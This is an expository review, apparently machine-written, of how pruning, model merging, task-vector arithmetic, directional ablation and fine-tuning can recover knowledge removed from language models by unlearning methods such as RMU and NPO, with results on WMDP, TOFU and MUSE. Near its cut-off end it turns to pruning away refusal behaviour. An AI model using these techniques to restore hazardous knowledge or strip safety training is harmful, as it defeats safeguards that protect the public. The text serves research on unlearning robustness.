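# Pruning, Model Merging and Task-Vector Arithmetic Against Machine Unlearning

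## What unlearning changes in a model, and what a holder of the weights can do to it

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned some chosen material. Somebody may ask a company to erase their personal data under a privacy law such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a publisher may object to a model that reproduces text from its books, and a developer may not want a chatbot to help with biological weapons. Deleting the training files afterwards doesn't change the model, because their content has already shaped its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output.

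Retraining a large language model from scratch without the unwanted data costs too much to repeat for every removal request, so most unlearning methods alter the trained model's weights with a short run of extra training. Anyone who holds the altered weights can change them again, and some changes need no training: setting weights to zero, rounding them, averaging them with another model's weights, or adding and subtracting the differences between models' weights. Whether these edits bring back the unlearned material seems to depend a good deal on how the unlearning changed the weights.

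### The forget set, the retain set and the update

In unlearning, the forget set is the data whose influence should be removed, and the retain set is the data on which the model should behave as before. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard definition, in which the two sets together make up the training data and the ideal result is a model trained on the retain set alone. This retrained model is the reference for judging complete removal.

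The definition fits language models a little less well. Nobody can list everything in a web-sized training corpus that bears on a topic, so *Machine Unlearning in Generative AI* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) defines the retain set as any data outside the forget set on which performance should hold. It also defines the forget set by the model's output. If the unwanted output is a customer's income, for example, no prompt should produce it. In many practical cases the retrained reference model does not exist, because nobody has paid to train it.

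If the original model has weights θ₀, the unlearned model has weights θ₀ + δ, where δ, the unlearning update, lists the change to each weight. (If a weight goes from 0.50 to 0.48, its entry in δ is −0.02.) A holder who knew δ could subtract it and recover the original model exactly. Without δ, a holder has to try less precise operations that might cancel enough of it to undo the unlearning.

### How three methods produce the update

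Gradient difference is the most direct method. Let π_θ(y|x) be the probability that a model with weights θ gives answer y to prompt x. The method minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GradDiff}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)],$$

where 𝔼 stands for an average over the dataset and λ sets the balance between the two parts. The first part is ordinary training run backwards (gradient ascent), which makes the forget-set answers less likely. The second is ordinary training on the retain set. The trouble is that a logarithm has no floor: as the probability of an answer falls from 0.01 to 0.0001 and onwards, the loss keeps improving and the weights keep moving. Zhang and colleagues show that in a simple classifier an example the model already gets wrong still contributes a gradient of constant size. They saw the consequences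 on questions about invented authors, from the benchmark that Maini, Feng and colleagues introduced in *TOFU* (2024). When the task was to forget 1% of the data, gradient ascent reached its best forgetting at the sixth training step, with or without the retain term, and then deteriorated sharply. Models that go this way tend to end up producing repeated words or gibberish.

Zhang and colleagues designed negative preference optimization, or NPO, to slow the runaway. It adapts a technique in which a model learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer. NPO drops the better answer and treats every forget-set answer as the worse one:

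$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta)=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\theta_0}(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied, for each example, by the weight $2\pi_\theta^\beta/(\pi_\theta^\beta+\pi_{\theta_0}^\beta)$. At the start the two probabilities are equal and the weight is 1. With β = 1, once an answer has become a hundred times less likely than it was, the weight is about 0.02 and the example barely affects the update. A smaller β makes the weight fall more slowly, and as β goes to zero NPO turns into gradient ascent. For a logistic model with nearly unrelated examples, Zhang and colleagues prove that the distance from the starting weights grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent but only logarithmically under NPO. A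 language model is far from that setting, but the experiments are consistent with this result. In practice, people usually add the retain term from gradient difference to NPO.

Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, acts on the inside of the model. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer turns every token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector of activations. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, pick one layer, draw a random unit vector u once, and train the model on

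$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\lVert h_\theta(t)-c\,u\rVert^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\lVert h_\theta(t)-h_{\theta_0}(t)\rVert^2,$$

where h(t) is the activation vector for token t at that layer, c sets how far out the target lies and α weights the retain part. Forget-set text drifts towards the random vector while retain-set text stays where it was. If every forget-set token reaches the same point, later layers cannot tell one from another, as *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) points out, and so the model has nothing to base an answer on. Li and colleagues found it enough to update three layers, the chosen one and the two before it, which means that δ is exactly zero everywhere else. That narrowness is a choice, not part of the loss: *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) describes an implementation that tunes the target layer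 and the set of trainable layers separately.

Dang, Hoang and colleagues (*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, 2025) argue that RMU and NPO are more similar than they appear, because randomizing the activations on forget-set text also raises the loss on it. Their derivation assumes small random noise, but RMU deliberately makes large changes to activations, so the argument better supports an analogy between the two methods than an equivalence.

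All three recipes, with NPO in its usual form, include a penalty for lost utility, which tends to keep δ small. This is clearest in RMU, whose retain term is exactly zero at δ = 0 and rises with any weight change that affects behaviour on retain-set text. Near θ₀ the penalty grows roughly as ½δᵀHδ, where the matrix H measures how sensitive retain-set behaviour is to each direction of change in the weights. Doubling δ along a sensitive direction therefore makes the penalty about four times as large. But the penalty depends on behaviour rather than on the size of δ itself, so the loss allows large changes in directions that don't affect retain-set behaviour. Low learning rates and short runs also help keep δ small. The size of δ matters later because rounding can erase a change much smaller than the rounding step.

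### Suppression and removal

Suppression leaves the knowledge in the weights but blocks its expression, while removal leaves nothing to recover. The two can produce identical outputs. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) accept either in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, where they describe the goal as the "deliberate suppression or removal" of specific knowledge. Suppression might be good enough for a company that keeps its weights private, but it may offer very little protection to anyone who publishes them.

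The evidence on RMU shows how easy it is to mistake masking knowledge for removing it. Li and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the right answer from a model's activations, on half of their hazardous-knowledge questions and tested them on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than chance at every layer, and they concluded that RMU does more than mask the information. They also acknowledged that a method that changes three layers may obfuscate more than it unlearns.

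Knowledge that probes can't find after RMU seems to remain in the model. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei et al., 2024) compared the activations of the original and unlearned models, took the average difference at each layer as a direction, and removed that direction while the model ran. Accuracy on the biology questions was 64.4% before unlearning, 29.9% after RMU, and 64.7% with the directions removed. Nobody trained the model between the last two measurements, so it could not have relearned the answers.

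The recovered share summarizes such results as the score regained divided by the score lost to unlearning. For RMU it is 34.8 points out of 34.5, or just over 100%. The same operation lifted an NPO model from 29.5% to 45.1%, a recovered share of about 45%. Successful recovery proves that the capability was suppressed, but the unrecovered 55% for NPO doesn't prove removal, because the operation may be poorly suited to NPO.

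The two can also mix within one model. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes RMU as flooding activations with junk whenever hazardous text appears. It reports that clearing the junk restored much but not all of the knowledge, and attributes the remainder to a deeper mechanism. Łucki and colleagues recovered more by removing a separate direction at each layer (they report 54.2% for removing a single direction), which suggests that at least part of that remainder was suppressed too. Dang and colleagues found that a single forget-set token in an otherwise harmless question can disrupt an unlearned model's answer, much as a planted trigger would, and they conclude that current methods hide knowledge instead of erasing it.

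### Editing weights without training

Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero, usually to make the model smaller or faster. Magnitude pruning removes the weights with the smallest absolute values and needs no data. Set-difference pruning removes weights that matter for one dataset but not another, so it can target the changes that unlearning made.

Targeted pruning needs a score for each weight. A common score, SNIP, multiplies a weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to it. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02 scores 0.01, a rough estimate of how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. Computing gradients takes a backward pass through the model, as training does. But the pruning is still an edit, because the gradients are only used to choose which weights to delete, and the surviving weights keep their values.

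Quantization stores each weight at lower precision by rounding it to one of a few allowed values. People routinely quantize models to fit them on cheaper hardware, usually with no intention of undoing unlearning.

Model merging combines several models of the same architecture into one, most simply by averaging their weights. Averaging an unlearned model with one that never went through unlearning halves δ, but also mixes in the second model's other differences.

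Weight arithmetic adds, subtracts and rescales the differences between models' weights. A task vector τ is the weights after fine-tuning on a task minus the weights before. Adding τ to a model tends to add the skill and subtracting it tends to weaken the skill, so one way to unlearn is to subtract a τ learned on the forget set, which is called task negation. Directional ablation, which undid RMU above, can also be done by editing weights. If a layer produces its output through a matrix W, replacing W with (I − rrᵀ)W removes the output's component along the unit direction r.

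Fine-tuning, which changes the weights by training on new data, is very effective. Łucki and colleagues trained unlearned models on ten examples unrelated to the hazardous questions, and accuracy on those questions rose to 61.6% for RMU and 52.7% for NPO. Results from fine-tuning on material close to the forget set are harder to interpret, because the training may teach the model the answers again. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged, as do optimized inputs, which are strings of text that an automated search tunes to get the model to answer. Results with optimized inputs depend heavily on the attacker's effort. Li and colleagues ran such a search on two questions and got gibberish from an RMU model after 2,500 steps, but Łucki and colleagues adapted the search to unlearning and reached 53.9% accuracy on the biology set.

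Pruning and rounding put no new text into the model, so a large, repeatable gain after either one has to come from something the weights still contained. After merging, the gain could instead have come from the other model, if that model has the knowledge.

### What the holder may have

How much someone can do to an unlearned model depends on what else they have. There are four cases, although a real adversary may be in several at once.

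- Only the unlearned weights. The holder can round them, rescale them or zero the small ones, but has no way to tell which part of any weight is δ.
- Sibling models from the same base. Developers often publish many fine-tuned versions of one base model. A sibling allows merging, and it gives a rough idea of where the weights stood before unlearning.
- Examples that resemble the forget set. These allow scored pruning, since the holder can measure which weights matter for the unlearned topic.
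- The original weights. Now δ is a subtraction away, and recovery has no practical point because the holder already has a model with the knowledge. Experiments of this kind are still informative about what δ consists of.

Łucki and colleagues assume access to the original model, or to an equivalent that fine-tuning can produce, but they also built a version of their ablation that needs neither.

Li and colleagues proposed RMU for providers who keep their weights private and let users see only the model's outputs through an interface. None of the four cases can arise in that setting unless the weights leak. Publishing the weights makes all four possible, and the developer cannot recall copies that others have already made. Łucki and colleagues say they tested unlearning under the harsher assumption that attackers have the weights because powerful open models are on the rise. Li and colleagues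 had not claimed that RMU would withstand such access.

### Three benchmarks

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Li and colleagues wrote them to test knowledge closely related to hazardous knowledge, while leaving out the most sensitive parts. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. On Zephyr-7B, a small open model, RMU cut accuracy from 63.7% to 31.2% in biology and from 44.0% to 28.2% in cybersecurity. The model's overall score on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, but its scores on MMLU's virology and computer-security questions fell sharply. The benchmark is still in use. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses WMDP's collections of domain papers and documents as the forget set and Wikipedia text as the retain set.

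WMDP is useful for studying recovery because it tests knowledge that a model picked up from many documents in its original training. It has no retrained reference model, so researchers can compare a score with chance and with the original model, but not with a model that never saw the material. The cybersecurity part is a weak measure of recovery because unlearning lowers the score by only about 16 points, so a few points of noise greatly change the recovered share. Li and colleagues stress that a high score does not make a model dangerous, since it may still lack the reasoning to use the facts.

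TOFU, which *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls the field's de facto testbed, supplies the missing reference model. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each. The experimenter fine-tunes a model on all of them and then tries to unlearn 2, 10 or 20 authors. Because the authors are fictional, a model fine-tuned only on the others has no information about them and can serve as the reference. The task is small enough that anyone can train this reference model. The main measure, forget quality, starts from a truth ratio, which compares the probability of several wrong answers with that of a reworded correct one. A statistical test then checks whether the unlearned model's ratios differ from the reference model's. Zhang and colleagues count a p-value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting, though strictly it means only that the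 test found no difference.

If pruning or rounding makes an unlearned TOFU model favour the true answers again, and the same operation does not shift the reference model towards them, the knowledge was still in the weights. This test is limited because TOFU models learn the facts in a brief round of fine-tuning just before the unlearning. Those facts may be stored quite differently from facts learned over months of training, so an edit that recovers them might not recover knowledge from longer training.

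MUSE applies the same design to real text, with separate parts for news articles and the Harry Potter books, and also compares unlearned models with retrained ones. It tests whether a model can answer questions about the content and whether it can continue a passage word for word. The second test is useful for judging recovery because a model can guess one in four multiple-choice answers correctly but is very unlikely to reproduce a paragraph of a novel by chance.

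## Theory of when a weight change can be separated and reversed

The idea that a difference between two sets of weights can carry a skill comes from work on fine-tuning. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the task vector τ, the change that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. To edit a model with weights θ they computed

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+\lambda\tau,$$

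where the number λ sets how far to go. Adding τ to the original model with λ = 1 reproduces the fine-tuned model, and λ = 0.5 goes half of the way there. A negative λ moves the original model away from the fine-tuned one, which is negation. Several task vectors can also go into one model. When Ilharco and colleagues added the vectors for eight image tasks together, the combined model kept 91.2% of the accuracy of eight specialised models. They chose λ by trying values on held-out data.

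Their negation experiments used CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions. For each of the eight tasks, which include recognising car models, traffic signs and handwritten digits, they subtracted the task vector from the original model. In the largest version of CLIP they tested, average accuracy on the task to be forgotten fell from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet, a general image test, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. Subtracting a random vector with the same size in each layer lowered ImageNet accuracy just as much but left the target accuracy at 60.9%, so the task vector's direction matters. The same approach worked on a small language model, GPT-2 Large. When they fine-tuned it on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model, the share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%.

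### Subtracting a known update

Somebody who wants to undo unlearning would treat the unlearning update δ as the vector to subtract. The simplest case takes one line:

$$(\theta_0+\delta)-\lambda\delta=\theta_0+(1-\lambda)\delta.$$

With λ = 1, the last term disappears, leaving exactly the original model. This holds for any network, any unlearning method and any size of δ, because it relies only on arithmetic. With λ = 0.5, half of every weight change remains, and a λ above 1 overshoots the original.

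A holder who can compute δ already has the original model, so the interesting cases are those where the holder has only an estimate, δ̂.

How much an estimate can cancel depends on its direction. Let c be the cosine similarity between δ and δ̂, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. With the best choice of λ, the length of the remaining change is

$$\min_\lambda\lVert\delta-\lambda\hat\delta\rVert=\lVert\delta\rVert\sqrt{1-c^2}.$$

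An estimate with c = 0.9 still leaves 44% of the length, and one with c = 0.5 leaves 87%. A random guess would remove almost none of it, because in a model with seven billion weights its cosine with δ would typically be around 0.00001. The holder doesn't know the best λ either, but can look for it by testing several values on a few questions about the unlearned topic.

### An example with three weights

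Distance between weights is a strict standard, and a holder may recover the knowledge without meeting it. For example, a toy model might have three weights and store two invented facts about a novelist, Orla Venn. Its confidence that she was born in the town of Tarsk is the sum of weights 1 and 2, and its confidence that she writes detective stories is the sum of weights 2 and 3. The developer wants to reduce the birthplace score to zero without changing the detective-story score. The smallest change that does this is δ = (−0.4, −0.2, +0.2).

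| Model | Weights | Birthplace (forget) | Detective stories (retain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.4, 0.2, 0.3) | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Unlearned | (0.0, 0.0, 0.5) | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| After subtracting half of δ | (0.2, 0.1, 0.4) | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| After subtracting all of δ | (0.4, 0.2, 0.3) | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| After subtracting a rough estimate | (0.3, 0.3, 0.5) | 0.6 | 0.8 |

For the last row, suppose the holder doesn't know δ but knows that the birthplace depends on weights 1 and 2, and guesses that unlearning lowered both by the same amount. The guess has a cosine of 0.87 with δ, so even the best λ leaves an error half as long as δ. The birthplace score still returns to exactly 0.6. The error affects only the detective-story score, which is now 0.8 instead of 0.5, and this may not matter to someone who only wants the birthplace.

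The rest of δ in that row lies in a direction that the birthplace score doesn't use. If real networks behaved like this, a holder would only need the part of δ that affects the forgotten material. But the toy model is linear, so it leaves out the interactions between weights in a real network, which can make the effect of one change depend on the others.

### When a change acts on its own

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, worked out what a network needs for task arithmetic to succeed, and named the property weight disentanglement. Suppose there are several task vectors τ₁, τ₂ and so on, and the inputs for task t form a set D_t. Write f(x; θ) for the output of the network on input x. The network is disentangled if

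$$f\Big(x;\theta_0+\sum_t\lambda_t\tau_t\Big)=\begin{cases}f(x;\theta_0+\lambda_t\tau_t)&\text{if }x\text{ belongs to }D_t,\\ f(x;\theta_0)&\text{if }x\text{ belongs to no task.}\end{cases}$$

Each task vector then changes the output on its own task's inputs and nowhere else. The definition assumes that the sets D_t don't overlap.

Linearity can't fully explain this behaviour. If fine-tuning changed the weights so little that the network was effectively linear, like the toy model, then replacing CLIP with its linear approximation around θ₀ should have preserved its accuracy. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this, accuracy on single tasks dropped significantly. Negation, however, caused more forgetting in the linear version. It reduced the largest model's accuracy on target tasks to 12.1%, compared with 18.0% for the ordinary network, and to 7.9% when they also did the fine-tuning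 in the linear version. ImageNet accuracy stayed near 72% in all three cases. Unlearning that keeps a model close to its linear regime might therefore leave a change that is easier to scale back, although these experiments don't test that directly.

They also measured how far a network falls short of the ideal. For two tasks, they compared the predictions of a model with only one task's vector to those of a model with both, and added the two rates of disagreement. If the second vector changes 4% of the predictions on the first task's inputs, and the first vector changes 6% on the second's, the disentanglement error is 0.10. For CLIP, the error was small near θ₀ and grew once they scaled the vectors beyond their original length. Networks with random weights don't have the property, so it must come from pre-training.

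If δ and the fine-tuning change σ of a sibling model are disentangled, a holder cannot recover the forgotten material by adding σ to the unlearned model, because σ has no effect on forget-set inputs. Averaging the two models may still help. It gives θ₀ + ½δ + ½σ, which behaves exactly like θ₀ + ½δ on those inputs, so any recovery comes from shrinking δ.

### Two theorems about negation

Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vector Bases*, prove a limit on the damage that negation does to other tasks. Let ℓ_j be the loss on some control task j. Subtracting the vector of another task i from the original model can raise that loss by at most

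$$\ell_j(\theta_0-\lambda\tau_i)-\ell_j(\theta_0)\le K_jC\left(\tfrac32+\varepsilon\right).$$

Here C is an upper limit on the squared length of the task vectors, K_j is an upper limit on the curvature of the loss on task j, and ε is the largest overlap between any two task vectors relative to their size. The proof assumes that fine-tuning ended where the gradient of each task's loss is zero, that the task vectors are short, that the losses are smooth near the fine-tuned models, and that λ is between 0 and 1.

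This theorem doesn't require task vectors to be nearly orthogonal, although people often describe that as the condition that makes negation work. Overlap only loosens the bound. With K = 2 and C = 0.01, the bound is 0.03 for perpendicular vectors and 0.05 for vectors that overlap completely (ε = 1). It is small mainly because the vectors are short and the losses are flat. Near-orthogonality is still realistic for CLIP, since Ilharco and colleagues found its task vectors close to perpendicular, with the largest exceptions among similar tasks such as different kinds of digit recognition.

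The bound also covers only the harm to control tasks, so negation could satisfy it without making the model forget anything. If a holder subtracts an estimate of δ, a result of this kind would limit the damage to the model's other abilities, but it couldn't guarantee that the lost knowledge returns.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, study forgetting in a much simpler network, a transformer with a single layer. Each task is a yes-or-no classification that depends on one pattern in the input. They combine the vectors for two tasks into a model with weights θ₀ + τ₁ + λτ₂, and prove that a suitable negative λ makes it fail at task 2 and keep task 1 if the two patterns are unrelated or opposed. They have no such guarantee for a negative λ if the patterns are aligned, so that learning one task helps with the other.

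They illustrated this by training a larger image model to tell odd digits from even ones, with the digits' colours as a clue. They changed the link between colour and answer to make the two tasks unrelated, opposed or aligned. For unrelated tasks, the best λ reduced accuracy on task 2 to 50.3%, about chance, and kept task 1 at 95.0%. For opposed tasks, it reduced accuracy on task 2 to 5.0%. For aligned tasks, the best λ they found was zero, meaning no subtraction, and accuracy on task 2 stayed at 90.5%.

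Li, Zhang and colleagues also prove that, in this simple setting, the guarantees still hold after keeping only the large rows of part of the task vector, or after replacing its matrices with matrices of rank 1. (The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in it.) If that carried over to unlearning updates, a holder would have to estimate a few directions instead of billions of numbers. But rank 1 is enough here because each task has only one pattern, and the researchers expect the necessary rank to grow with the number of patterns. Forgetting a single author might therefore leave a change of much lower rank than forgetting a field of biology, though the rank of real updates has to be measured.

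### Does an unlearning update meet the assumptions?

A task vector comes from training a model to do one thing well, whereas an unlearning update usually comes from training a model to do one thing badly while using a retain set to preserve the rest of its behavior. This affects the theory's assumptions in different ways.

The assumption that training ends at a point with zero gradient is the hardest to defend. Gradient ascent has no such point. Gradient difference could converge where the forget and retain terms balance, and NPO at least slows down, but developers often stop after a fixed number of steps. The assumption that the vector δ is short is much safer, since the retain penalty tends to keep it small.

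The inputs are probably not separate for the topics people most want to remove. RMU lowers scores on ordinary virology, which suggests that hazardous and harmless biology are more like the aligned digit tasks than the unrelated ones. TOFU's fictional authors are probably easier to separate, although the questions about them resemble each other.

The retain set gives some support to orthogonality. In the toy model, δ is exactly perpendicular to (0, 1, 1), the direction that would raise or lower the detective-story score, because the developer required that score to stay the same. However, this protects only material that the retain set represents, and it turns δ away from the direction that the forget set alone would suggest. This is why the rough guess in the toy example missed the +0.2 on the third weight and damaged the retained fact.

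The retain term penalises changes in behaviour at the full δ, but no term in the loss applies at half of δ. In a linear model, preserving behaviour at the full δ also preserves it at half of δ, but in a deep network it may not. Subtracting exactly δ is still safe, because it needs none of these assumptions. They matter when the holder subtracts only part of δ, or something that resembles it.

### Standing in for the missing original

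A holder can estimate δ by subtracting an approximation of θ₀ from the unlearned weights. Even an approximation close to θ₀ can have an error larger than δ. Suppose θ₀ has length 100, a sibling differs from it by a vector of length 1, and δ has length 0.2. The sibling matches θ₀ to within 1%, but its error is five times as long as δ.

A public base model is the most obvious candidate. If B is its weights and κ is the weight change from the private fine-tuning that produced the original model, then θ₀ = B + κ and the unlearned model is B + κ + δ. The holder can compute κ + δ but can't separate the two. How much this matters depends on when the model learned the material. If that happened in pre-training, as with the knowledge that WMDP tests, B already contains it, and the holder may only lack the chat training in κ. If it happened during the private fine-tuning, as in TOFU, B never contained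 the material, and scaling down κ + δ removes the facts along with the unlearning.

Disguising an unlearned model's weights would probably not prevent such comparisons if its base model is public. *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* (2026) examines defences that multiply fine-tuned weights by a secret matrix to prevent merging with other models. The task vector is tiny compared with the base weights, so the disguised model is almost the same as a disguised base model. An attacker can therefore align it with the public base and recover the fine-tuned weights without knowing how the defence works.

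Siblings are useful if they branched off before the unlearning. With one sibling θ₀ + σ, the holder's estimate of the update is δ − σ, and subtracting λ times this estimate gives

$$\theta_0+(1-\lambda)\delta+\lambda\sigma.$$

At λ = 1 the result is the sibling itself. If the sibling still has the forgotten knowledge, the holder could use it directly, so the arithmetic is only worthwhile for someone who also wants the unlearned model's skills. A single sibling also gives a poor estimate of δ. If σ is perpendicular to δ and five times as long, the cosine between the estimate and δ is about 0.2, and even the best λ leaves 98% of δ in place.

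Averaging many siblings reduces the error if their differences from the original are independent. The length of the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of siblings, so it takes 25 siblings to bring the error in this example down to the length of δ. Anything the siblings have in common, such as the same chat training, doesn't average out.

Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, got much further by making a stronger assumption, that the sibling models were fine-tuned from the same original with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). This common method leaves a weight matrix fixed and adds a low-rank matrix to it. A rank-16 change to a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns is determined by about 131,000 numbers, while the matrix itself has 16.8 million, so each LoRA sibling provides far more numbers than it adds unknowns.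 Under full fine-tuning, each sibling adds as many unknowns as it provides numbers, so collecting more siblings can't determine the original without further assumptions.

Spectral DeTuning, the method of Horwitz and colleagues, needs several LoRA models from the same original. It requires no training data and works even if the owners have merged the low-rank parts into the published weights. It can also estimate the ranks and detect a model that comes from a different original. The table compares it with plain averaging. The reductions are calculated from the errors that Horwitz and colleagues report, which they average over layers on a logarithmic scale.

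| Original model | Siblings | Squared error after averaging | Squared error after Spectral DeTuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer (image classifier) | 5 | 4.1 times smaller | about 10¹¹ times smaller |
| Stable Diffusion (image generator) | 5 | 4.2 times smaller | about 10¹¹ times smaller |
| Mistral-7B, chat fine-tuning | 12 | 4.2 times smaller | about 10⁸ times smaller |
| Mistral-7B, preference tuning | 8 | 7.1 times smaller | about 10¹² times smaller |

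If the siblings' changes were independent, averaging n siblings would divide the squared error by n. Three of the four cases come fairly close to this. The twelve chat models fall well short, probably because they all learned from the same collection of dialogues and so changed partly in the same way. Spectral DeTuning recovered the original model's behaviour as well as its weights. In a Stable Diffusion experiment, images from each model were compared with the original model's images on a measure of visual difference where 0 means identical. A fine-tuned model scored 0.514, the averaged model 0.482, and the recovered model 0.009. The five fine-tunes in that experiment came from an online marketplace, so the siblings an attacker needs are publicly available.

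The method recovers whatever weights the siblings share, so its use against unlearning depends on whether they branched off before or after the unlearning. If a developer unlearns first and then publishes a dozen LoRA versions of the result, those versions share the unlearned weights, and the holder learns nothing about δ. The same is true of several releases from one developer that all came after the unlearning. If the siblings branched off earlier, they can reveal θ₀, and an unlearned model whose own update used LoRA could serve as one of them. Horwitz and colleagues leave full fine-tuning as an open problem and call it probably the hardest case.

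### What the two versions reveal together

An attacker who holds both the original and the unlearned model can learn more than from the original alone. In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) show this for exact unlearning, which retrains the model from the start without the forget set. They fine-tuned two models from the same pre-trained weights, one on all the data and the other on everything except the forget set, so the second model had nothing from the forget set to recover.

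Their attack combines the two models' predictions for the next word, rather than doing arithmetic on their weights, and favours words that became less likely when the forget set was left out. Suppose the original model gives "London" a probability of 0.40 and "Tarsk" 0.30 as Orla Venn's birthplace, while the retrained model gives 0.50 and 0.05. The original model alone would answer London, but Tarsk lost most of its probability without the forget set, which suggests that the forget set contained it. The attacker needs to know how each text begins, usually its first half or, for TOFU, the question.

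On the news articles in MUSE, the small model Phi-1.5 exactly reproduced 10.1% of the remaining text when the attacker used only the original model, 0.4% when they used only the retrained model, and 22.4% when they used both. For Llama-2-7B, using both raised the rate only from 38.4% to 43.8%, and Wu and colleagues found that the advantage shrinks as the original memorises more. In a simulation with invented patient records, the rate rose from 14% to 21%. Most of the leak comes from the original model in all of these cases except Phi-1.5 on MUSE and WMDP, where adding the retrained model more than doubles it. The removal itself was complete, so the leak does not count against it. Adding unrelated data to the retraining hardly helped, and adding enough noise to block the attack badly damaged the model.

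*TRACE* (2026) uses weight differences to search for unlearned text, without needing to know how the text begins. A language model's embedding layer stores a row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. Unlearning a text changes the rows of the tokens that occur in it, so comparing this layer before and after unlearning gives a list of candidate words. The attack then searches for sequences of these words to which the original model assigns a much higher probability than the unlearned model does. The attacker already has the original weights, so the attack doesn't try to rebuild them.

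The experiments cover gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO and related methods. After NPO removed eight MUSE texts at a time from Llama-2-7B, the attack reconstructed 95% of them word for word, compared with 37.5% for a similar search using only the original model's probabilities. With 128 texts at a time, the rate was still 74%. In a smaller model, limiting the attack to output probabilities instead of weights lowered the rate from 76% to 55%, so the weight differences contribute a good deal. These models had memorised the texts over several rounds of fine-tuning, and *TRACE* reports weaker reconstruction after fewer rounds.

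Compressing the unlearned model gave limited protection. Rounding its weights to four bits left the rate at 95%. Pruning half of the weights made the reconstructions much worse, but it also lowered the model's perplexity on the unlearned texts from 16.1 to 5.1. Lower perplexity means that a model predicts a text better, so the pruning had probably undone part of the unlearning.

Exact retraining sharply reduced the attack's success, but the attack still recovered a small fraction of the texts. The experiments don't include RMU. The original form of RMU doesn't change the embedding layer, so comparing the embeddings would give no list of words, but an attacker could still search for text that is likely under the original model and unlikely under the unlearned one.

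## Controlled experiments with targeted pruning

Someone who has the model's weights but no good estimate of δ can still look for the weights through which δ acts and set them to zero. This can only work if unlearning leaves most of the model's mechanisms intact and adds a small change that interferes with them. Łucki and colleagues tried this on models unlearned with RMU and NPO, taking the idea from an earlier study of ordinary fine-tuning.

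### A wrapper around a surviving skill

The earlier study, *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), used tasks simple enough to trace inside a network. It trained small transformers to count letters in strings generated by a formal grammar. In one version, the training examples for counting were almost all about the letter a, with only one in a thousand about b. The study then fine-tuned the model to count b on strings that always contained one more b than a. A model can solve that task by learning to count b, or by counting a as before and adding one.

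A model that takes the shortcut computes g(f(x)), where f is the old skill and g is a small added step that Jain and colleagues call a wrapper. For a string with four a's and five b's, f returns 4 and g changes it to 5. From its outputs, the model seems to have forgotten how to count a's, but it still computes f internally.

To test this, they searched the fine-tuned model for the neurons whose removal would most reduce the loss on counting a, and deleted them. Removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the ability to count a, and the ability to count b declined accordingly. This worked in models fine-tuned at a hundredth of the original learning rate. At a tenth of the original rate, simple classifiers trained on the model's activations recovered the count of a less accurately, so larger updates may do more than wrap the old skill.

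Jain and colleagues also trained language models on short children's stories and then fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists. They tested recovery by further training rather than pruning. In one case, the share of stories with a twist rose from 12% to 56% after 30 training steps. A control model whose original training included no twists also started at 12% but reached only 31%, so the first model was probably reusing an ability it had kept through fine-tuning.

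The pruning result comes from tiny networks that were fine-tuned to learn a new task, and the old skill disappeared as a side effect. Unlearning trains directly against the old knowledge, so it might damage that knowledge more.

### Separating refusals from general ability

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) moved to full-sized chat models, the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama-2-chat. They wanted to find the weights that make the model refuse harmful requests. This is difficult because refusing a request requires interpreting it first, so many of the weights that matter for refusals also matter for other tasks.

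For each weight w, they computed the SNIP score as an average over examples x from a dataset:

$$I(w)=\mathbb{E}_x\left|\,w\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial w}\right|,$$

where 𝓛(x) is the model's loss on the example. Setting w to zero changes the loss by roughly −w·∂𝓛/∂w, and taking the absolute value for each example before averaging keeps opposite effects on different examples from cancelling out.

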